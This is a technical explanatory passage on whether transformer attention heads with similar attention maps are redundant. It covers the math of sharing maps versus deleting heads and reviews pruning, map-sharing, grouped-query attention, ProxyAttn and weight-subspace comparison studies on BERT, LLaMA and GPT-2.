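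Features can also include information that attention maps lack. In their study of protein models, Pomerants and colleagues found that some heads that favour particular amino acids also score highly on attending at a fixed distance. They therefore replaced amino acids in one copy of the repeated segment and measured how much each head's attention changed. It barely changes for fixed-distance heads but changes more for heads that respond to the sequence. Another feature, the induction score, partly measures copying, meaning whether the head's output favours the amino acid it attends to. In ESM-3, k-means on these and other features gave 99 fixed-distance heads, 43 amino-acid heads and 7 induction heads.

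The shape of a head's map is also a poor guide to the head's importance to the model. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) used the 400 labelled maps from the 2019 study to classify the heads that best survived its pruning of BERT. The correlation between surviving and having a heterogeneous map was only 0.015, and 0.025 after weighting the attention by the length of the copied vectors. Heads with heterogeneous maps should have survived more often if those maps contained most of the useful linguistic information. Many of the important heads had diagonal maps.

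## Whether heads with similar maps can replace one another

If several heads have nearly the same map, a model can save work by computing the map once for all of them, or by keeping one head and removing the others. The formula for a head's output shows why sharing the map is usually much safer.

### Two heads with the same map

Let $X$ be the table of token vectors that enter a layer, with one row per token, and let $A$ be a head's attention map. The head's value and output matrices combine into a single matrix $M$ (in the earlier notation, $M = (W_O W_V)^\top$), and the head adds $AXM$ to the token vectors. If two heads in the same layer have the same map, together they add

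$$AXM_1 + AXM_2 = AX(M_1 + M_2)$$

The model can therefore compute $A$ only once without changing its output. Deleting the second head, however, removes $AXM_2$. That loss depends on what the second head copies, and the similarity between the two heads' maps does not reduce it.

In the earlier example of "the cat sat", two heads had the same map but different values. Their mixtures for "sat" were (0.33, 0.91) and (−0.49, 0). Suppose the output matrices pass these mixtures on unchanged.

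| What the model does | Joint output for "sat" |
|---|---|
| Runs both heads in full | (−0.16, 0.91) |
| Computes one map, keeps both sets of values | (−0.16, 0.91) |
| Deletes the second head | (0.33, 0.91) |
| Replaces the second head with a copy of the first | (0.66, 1.82) |

In this example, replacing the second head with a copy of the first does even more damage than deleting it.

By the same formula, the two heads can always be merged into one with the matrix $M_1 + M_2$, but the merged head may need to be wider. In BERT-base, a head's values have 64 components, so $M$ has a rank of at most 64 and can pass on at most 64 independent directions of information. The sum of two such matrices can have a rank of 128. To reproduce it, one stacks the two value matrices and puts the two output matrices side by side, which gives a head with 128 value components. Merging therefore saves one map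 and one set of queries and keys, but the total number of value components stays the same.

The ordinary width is sometimes enough. If $M_2$ is half of $M_1$, for example, one can delete the second head and multiply the first head's output matrix by 1.5. More generally, the ordinary width is enough if both heads read the same 64 directions of the token vectors or both write to the same 64.

Real maps are rarely identical, so sharing one causes some error. If the second head borrows the first head's map, the error in its mixture for token $i$ is

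$$\sum_j (\alpha^{(1)}_{ij} - \alpha^{(2)}_{ij}) \, v_j$$

where the $v_j$ are the second head's values. The length of this error is at most the share of attention moved times the largest distance between any two of the values. As two maps become more alike, the error from sharing therefore shrinks to zero, while the loss from deletion does not.

The entries of a distance matrix therefore also limit the share of attention moved, which is at most about $1.18\sqrt{JS}$, with the divergence in bits. The same limit holds for averages over tokens. Even a divergence of 0.01 bits allows up to about 12% of the attention to go to the wrong tokens.

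Heads in different layers act on different token vectors. If a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 7 have the same map, they add $AX_3M_1$ and $AX_7M_2$, which don't combine into one term. No single head could replace both, because $X_7$ hasn't been computed yet when layer 3 runs. The model could still save the map from layer 3 and reuse it in layer 7, which is exact on any input where the two maps are identical. But the weights can't guarantee that they will be. Two heads with the same query and key matrices have the same map on every input if they are in the same layer, but generally not if they are in different layers, because the layers in between change the token vectors.

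### Keeping one BERT head per group

Bian and colleagues tested deletion directly, using the distances between the 144 heads of BERT-base. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Run random token sequences through the model and compute a distance matrix, or average several matrices from different distance measures.
2. Divide the heads into groups by spectral clustering, with as many groups as there are heads to keep. Pruning 75% of the heads means 36 groups, and pruning 85% means 22.
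3. Keep one representative from each group, chosen by silhouette score, and delete the others.
4. Fine-tune the smaller model on each of the eight GLUE tasks.

Because the first three steps use no task data, the researchers could delete the same heads for all eight tasks. They tried pruning ratios from 5% to 95% in steps of 5 percentage points and fine-tuned ten times at each. They don't say which of their seven distance measures they used for the final groups.

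On SST-2, MRPC, QQP and RTE, the loss stayed below 5% with 85% of the heads removed. On MNLI and QNLI, it stayed below 5% with up to 75% removed. Results on CoLA and STS-B were worse, which Bian and colleagues tentatively attribute to fluctuations from small development sets. That explanation is doubtful, because the development sets of MRPC and RTE are even smaller, with 408 and 277 examples.

A loss of 5% is also more serious on some tasks than on others. If a model scores 70% on a task with two possible answers, where guessing scores about 50%, losing five points removes a quarter of its gain over guessing.

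At ratios below 15%, the deletions mostly affected the first four layers. Between 25% and 75%, they affected the early and deep layers more than the middle ones, although seven heads in the last two layers remained every time. Some middle heads remained even at the highest ratios. Bian and colleagues suggest that the early heads capture superficial features that matter less for the tasks, and that after the middle layers the token vectors already contain most of the information needed for a task.

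These results seem to conflict with those of Guan and colleagues, who disabled 102 of BERT-large's 384 heads and saw accuracy fall from 83% to 5%. But they removed an entire family of heads and did not retrain the model, whereas Bian and colleagues kept one head from every group and fine-tuned afterwards. Fine-tuning can change all the remaining weights, so a surviving head can learn to copy some of what its deleted neighbours copied, and the feed-forward layers can adjust to the missing input. The model may also learn a way to solve the task that doesn't require what the deleted heads did.

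All the published scores were measured after fine-tuning, so they don't show how much damage pruning did or how much of it fine-tuning repaired. Measuring BERT's error in predicting masked words after pruning but before any further training would show how well the representative heads replace their groups. If the error hardly changed, the deleted heads were functional duplicates. If it rose sharply and fine-tuning restored the task scores, the model had enough spare capacity to recover.

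The other gap is that Bian and colleagues compare their pruned models with the full BERT, but not with models that lost the same number of heads at random. They say that comparing pruning methods is beyond the scope of their paper. So the results show that BERT can do without most of its heads on several tasks, but not that the distance matrix is a good way to choose which heads to remove.

A fair control would delete the same number of heads from each layer, since otherwise the depth of the deleted heads alone could explain a difference. Another test would keep 36 heads from only a few of the 36 groups. If heads in a group can replace one another, this model should do clearly worse than one that keeps a head from every group.

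### Heads that a different criterion removes

One can also approach the question from the other side, by pruning heads without looking at their maps and then checking which ones are gone. *VTrans* makes this possible. It multiplies each number that the heads produce by a random factor

$$z = \mu + \epsilon \sigma$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and training sets $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The training objective rewards good predictions and charges a price for every factor that lets much information through. If the ratio $\mu^2/\sigma^2$ is very small, the noise drowns out the signal, and the method deletes that part of the model. Throughout the pruning, the shrinking model also learns to imitate the full one.

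On SST-2, a task of judging whether film reviews are positive, the researchers compared BERT-base with a version half its size that did about equally well. The method often removed heads that attend mostly to [CLS], [SEP] or the current token, heads that focus on words like "the", and heads with broad attention. Average attention to special tokens was much lower among the remaining heads, and fewer heads were left in layers 10 to 12. Attention also shifted from the current token towards its neighbours.

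This selection probably leaves heads that are further apart. Two heads that give most of their attention to the same [SEP] must be close, so removing many such heads should raise the average distance among the rest. *VTrans* reports that its results fit the view that this kind of training produces representations with less overlap.

Heads with similar attention maps may be removable even if they cannot replace one another. Heads that attend to a delimiter have similar maps and often contribute little to the model's output. Deleting one of these idle heads has little effect, even though no other head takes over its function. A test of replacement would need pairs of heads that have similar maps and are both active.

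*VTrans* trains the model during and after pruning, so its scores, like those of Bian and colleagues, don't show how much damage the deletions did before the model adapted. It also prunes much more than heads, including whole layers and parts of the token vectors, so its overall scores are weak evidence about the heads alone.

### Sharing maps without retraining

CHAI (Agarwal et al., 2024) provides a cleaner test because it changes a finished model without further training. It is designed for models that generate text one token at a time. These models store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

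The idea came from correlations between attention scores. On an example sentence, the 32 heads in one layer of LLaMA-7B formed two pairs and a group of the remaining 28, with correlations above 0.95 within each group. Some of this agreement probably comes from attention sinks, since many LLaMA-7B heads attended mostly to the first token in another example.

The number of groups in each layer comes from the elbow plots for 1,024 texts described earlier and is the same for all inputs, but the heads in each group can change with the prompt. For each new prompt, the model runs all its heads on the first five tokens, and k-means assigns the heads to groups. After that, the model computes the attention map for only one head per group. It discards the other heads' keys but keeps every head's values.

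Five tokens is very little text, and causal masking makes heads look more alike on short inputs, so one might expect these groups to fall apart later. Agarwal and colleagues found instead that membership rarely changed after the fifth token. They also tested fixed groups based on the 1,024 texts, and a version in which the heads of a group share their values as well as their map. These are the accuracies for LLaMA-7B on five question-answering tests:

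| | PIQA | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.8 | 76.1 | 47.5 | 72.8 | 76.0 |
| Shared maps, groups set per prompt | 77.8 | 72.9 | 47.0 | 73.1 | 76.1 |
| Shared maps, fixed groups | 75.8 | 71.8 | 43.8 | 70.3 | 75.2 |
| Shared maps and values | 61.9 | – | 41.3 | – | – |

Sharing maps between heads lowered scores by at most 3.2 points, and by less in the larger models (at most 0.2 points for LLaMA-33B and 0.6 for OPT-66B). Fixed groups of heads did worse on every test than groups chosen for each prompt, so which heads can share a map depends partly on the text, and an average distance over many texts doesn't show this.

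Accuracy fell much further when the heads shared values as well as maps. On PIQA, where guessing scores 50% because each question has two possible answers, the original model scores 79.8%, the model with shared maps 77.8%, and the model that also shares values 61.9%. These LLaMA-7B heads are similar enough to use one another's maps, but they copy different information, as the formula allows.

The last row of the table doesn't show how much deleting the redundant heads would reduce performance, though. Each head in a group presumably still applied its own output matrix to the copied values, and training had fitted that matrix to different values. As in the example with "sat", copying another head's values can do more harm than having the head output nothing. Setting the redundant heads' outputs to zero would test deletion directly.

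Unlike the BERT experiment, the CHAI experiment has a random baseline. Agarwal and colleagues compared CHAI with models that combine 4, 8, 16 or 24 heads at random, plotting accuracy against the amount of arithmetic. They report that CHAI had the best trade-off between the two. The distances between heads are therefore useful for choosing which maps a model can share.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared CHAI with DejaVu, which predicts which parts of a model aren't needed for the current text and skips them, including heads with nearly uniform attention. A rule for finding dispensable heads in one model can evidently fail in another. Skipping half of OPT-66B lowered accuracy by at most 4 points. In LLaMA-7B, skipping only 10% lowered it by between 3 and 7 points, and skipping half lowered it by 51 points on HellaSwag. They point out that OPT-66B had several uniform heads on their example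 sentence, while LLaMA-7B had none.

For prompts of 2,048 tokens, CHAI produced the first token of the answer up to 1.73 times faster, including clustering time. It shrank the KV cache by up to 21.4%, entirely by discarding keys. These savings depend on every head having its own keys, which is no longer common.

### Heads that already share keys and values

Yamagiwa and colleagues note that recent large models commonly use designs such as grouped-query attention. In this design, several heads share one set of keys and values, but each head has its own queries and output matrix. The main purpose is to shrink the KV cache. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set.

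This changes the result about merging. Suppose two heads from the same key-value group have the same map. They also have the same value matrix $W_V$, so the sum of their combined matrices is

$$M_1 + M_2 = \big( (W_{O,1} + W_{O,2}) \, W_V \big)^\top$$

If two heads in the same key-value group have identical attention maps, an engineer can delete one and add its output matrix to the other's without changing the model's behaviour. The merged head is no wider than an ordinary one. Without this correction, deleting the head removes its contribution to the model.

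The earlier result still holds for heads from different key-value groups, and merging two such heads may require twice the width. Anyone assessing redundancy in a current model should therefore check which heads share keys and values before interpreting the distances.

Grouped-query attention also reduces what a model can gain from sharing maps. If four heads with the same map come from four different key-value groups, computing the map once avoids computing it three more times, but the model must still store all four sets of keys because other heads use them. If the four heads instead make up one whole group, sharing the map saves the same arithmetic but again no memory, because the model already stores only one set of keys.

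Sharing keys can also make heads' maps similar, apart from anything the heads learned separately. This may be why *VSPrefill* found such similar maps within key-value groups. But heads with the same keys can still attend to different tokens. If two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), a head with the query (5, 0) attends almost entirely to the first token, and a head with the query (0, 5) attends almost entirely to the second.

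### One proxy for a whole layer

*ProxyAttn* works with models of this newer kind and claims that one head can represent all 32 in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The heads share only a ranking of the text in this method, so the claim does not imply extreme redundancy. The method speeds up the reading of long prompts in four steps.

1. Average the queries of all the heads in a layer, and average their keys. The result is an artificial proxy head.
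2. Compute the proxy's attention on a sample of the tokens, divide the text into blocks, and score each block by the highest attention weight in it.
3. For each real head, estimate how many blocks it needs to cover a given share of its attention, such as 95%. The estimate uses only the queries at the end of the prompt.
4. Let each head compute its own attention over that number of top-ranked blocks and skip the rest.

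Every head thus keeps its own weights and its own values. The proxy decides only which blocks come first in the queue.

This works because heads differ less in which tokens they attend to most than in how much attention they give each one. The researchers took the 1,024 tokens that received the most attention from one head, in a text of about 8,000 tokens, and added up the attention that another head gave them. Outside the first layer, the total was usually very high. Heads differed mainly in how concentrated their attention was. For example, the distributions (0.94, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) rank four tokens in the same order, but their JS divergence is 0.27 bits. Clustering by JS divergence could easily separate two such heads, even though the same ranking of tokens works for both.

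The overlap was still substantial after the researchers removed the attention sinks, rescaled the remaining weights and repeated the comparison. They did this because a sink that all the heads attend to will appear in any list of favoured tokens, and so could have accounted for much of the overlap.

On RULER, a collection of artificial tasks with texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.5 with full attention and 90.2 with *ProxyAttn*, which skipped 69% of the attention computation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.9 with full attention and 87.3 with 61% skipped. For texts of 256,000 tokens, attention ran up to 10.3 times faster. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama with 64 heads per layer, using one proxy per layer halved the time needed to process long prompts, but the score fell from 65.0 to 62.2.

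Each head needs its own budget. When the researchers gave every head the same number of blocks, performance fell much more as they skipped more of the text, because heads with broad attention lost too much. So even in Llama, one head can't simply replace the others.

Qwen2.5-7B needs about four proxies per layer, which the researchers suspect is related to its large key-value groups, in which seven heads share each set of keys. The model has four such groups per layer, and the experiment allowed at most four proxies. The result is therefore no evidence that heads from different key-value groups can share a ranking without loss, and more than four proxies might work even better.

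### Predicting one head's keys and values from others

Heads can also be redundant without having similar maps. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a head's queries, keys and values can be calculated from those of a few other heads. The researchers ran 150 web texts, about 30,000 tokens, through several models. For each target head, they chose the best predictors from the same and earlier layers and fitted the matrix that best converts the predictors' vectors into the target's.

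$R^2$ measures the share of the variation that the prediction explains. For keys in Llama-3.1-8B, the average $R^2$ was 0.71 with three predictors and 0.76 with five. With one predictor, the average was below 0.05 in a randomly initialised copy of the model, while the median was 0.57 in the trained model, so the heads come to depend on one another during training. In OLMo-2-7B, the best predictors were mostly in other layers at early checkpoints and mostly in the same layer at later ones.

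Predictable keys don't imply similar maps. Under grouped-query attention, two heads in a group have identical keys, but their maps can still differ because their queries differ. The prediction also allows any linear conversion, so two heads may encode the same information about a token in entirely different numbers. Predictability can save memory, because the model can store the keys and values of some heads and calculate the others when it needs them.

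Storing only half of the heads this way reduced average accuracy on five tests from 63.6% to 58.1% in Qwen3-32B, from 58.5% to 54.0% in Falcon3-10B, and from 55.7% to 45.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also separated keys from values, using maths tests and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B:

| What the model reconstructs for half of the heads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.8% |
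| Keys | 34.8% |
| Values | 32.5% |
| Keys and values | 30.0% |

Reconstructing values did more than twice as much damage as reconstructing keys. This fits the result for LLaMA-7B, where heads could share maps but not values, although the two experiments use different methods.

The weights of OLMo-2-7B suggest a reason. To see how much the key matrices of a layer overlap, the researchers added up the ranks of the individual matrices and subtracted the rank of all of them together:

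$$OD = \sum_{h} \text{rank}(W_{K,h}) - \text{rank}\big([W_{K,1}, \ldots, W_{K,H}]\big)$$

This measure is zero if each head reads its own directions, and it grows as heads read the same ones. During training it rose steeply for keys, more slowly for queries, and hardly at all for values. Heads in a layer increasingly use the same features of a token to decide where to attend, but they still copy information from largely separate directions.

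The conversion matrices also depend on the kind of text used to fit them. When the researchers fitted them to grade-school maths problems, the instruction-tuned Llama's score on a programming test fell from 58% to 20%. When they fitted them to programming tasks, the score still fell to 40%. A head that is easy to reconstruct on one kind of text may be hard to reconstruct on another, just as a head that is idle on one kind may be active on another.

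### Comparing weights instead of maps

Since deletion depends on what a head copies, it makes sense to compare the weights that do the copying. The projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues does this without any input text. Each weight matrix of a head can read or write only a limited set of directions, which form a subspace of the space of token vectors. The kernel measures how far two such subspaces overlap. If $U$ and $U'$ are tables whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, then

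$$PK = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The angles $\theta_i$ come from pairing the directions of the two subspaces, starting with the closest pair. In GPT2-small, where each head has 64 dimensions, the kernel ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. Two random subspaces would score about 5.3, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so a score of 7 is far above chance.

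Applying the kernel to the value matrices compares what information two heads read from each token, which a comparison of their maps leaves out. Suppose two heads in one layer have the same map. If their value subspaces score 64, they read the same directions, and a single head of ordinary width can replace both. If the subspaces score 0, the heads read entirely different information from the same tokens, and only the map is redundant. If the maps differ but the value subspaces are the same, the model could store a single set of values for both heads, as grouped-query attention does.

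Scores in between are harder to interpret. A score of 10 could mean that two heads share exactly 10 directions and differ in the other 54, in which case the merged head needs at most 118 value components instead of 128. It could also mean that all 64 pairs of directions overlap slightly but none match exactly, in which case an exact merger may still need all 128.

The kernel also ignores how strongly a head uses each direction. A head that adds a piece of information to a token's vector would have the same subspaces as one that subtracts it. Because the kernel uses no text, it also can't account for correlations between the features of real tokens. Two heads that read different directions will still produce related outputs if those directions usually vary together in the token vectors. That may be why other heads partly predict a head's values even when the value matrices hardly overlap.

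Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the kernel on GPT2-small heads whose roles earlier research had established in a task where the model has to complete sentences with the right name. Some of these heads copy names, for example, and others attend to the previous token. The researchers used the kernel to compare the query, key, value and output matrices of every pair of heads. On average, a randomly chosen pair with the same role scored higher than a randomly chosen other pair 81% of the time.

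Heads with the same role therefore tend to have more similar weights, but the kernel is poor at detecting such pairs. Pairs with the same role are so rare among the 10,296 pairs that even a fairly good ranking puts many false matches near the top. The kernel averaged only 0.047 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision (the share of selected pairs that are correct) with recall (the share of correct pairs that are selected). This was still the best score of the five weight comparisons tested, and the kernel also scored highest in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

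Sharing a role is a different matter from being replaceable, as the previous-token heads that Bushnaq and colleagues studied suggest.

Researchers could test replaceability by choosing pairs of active heads from the same layer that have nearly the same map but vary in how much their value matrices overlap. For each pair, they would delete one head, adjust the other's output matrix to compensate as well as possible, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They would then measure how much worse the model predicts text. If the damage fell steadily as the overlap rose, researchers could use map similarity and value-matrix overlap together to identify functional duplicates that neither measure can identify alone.
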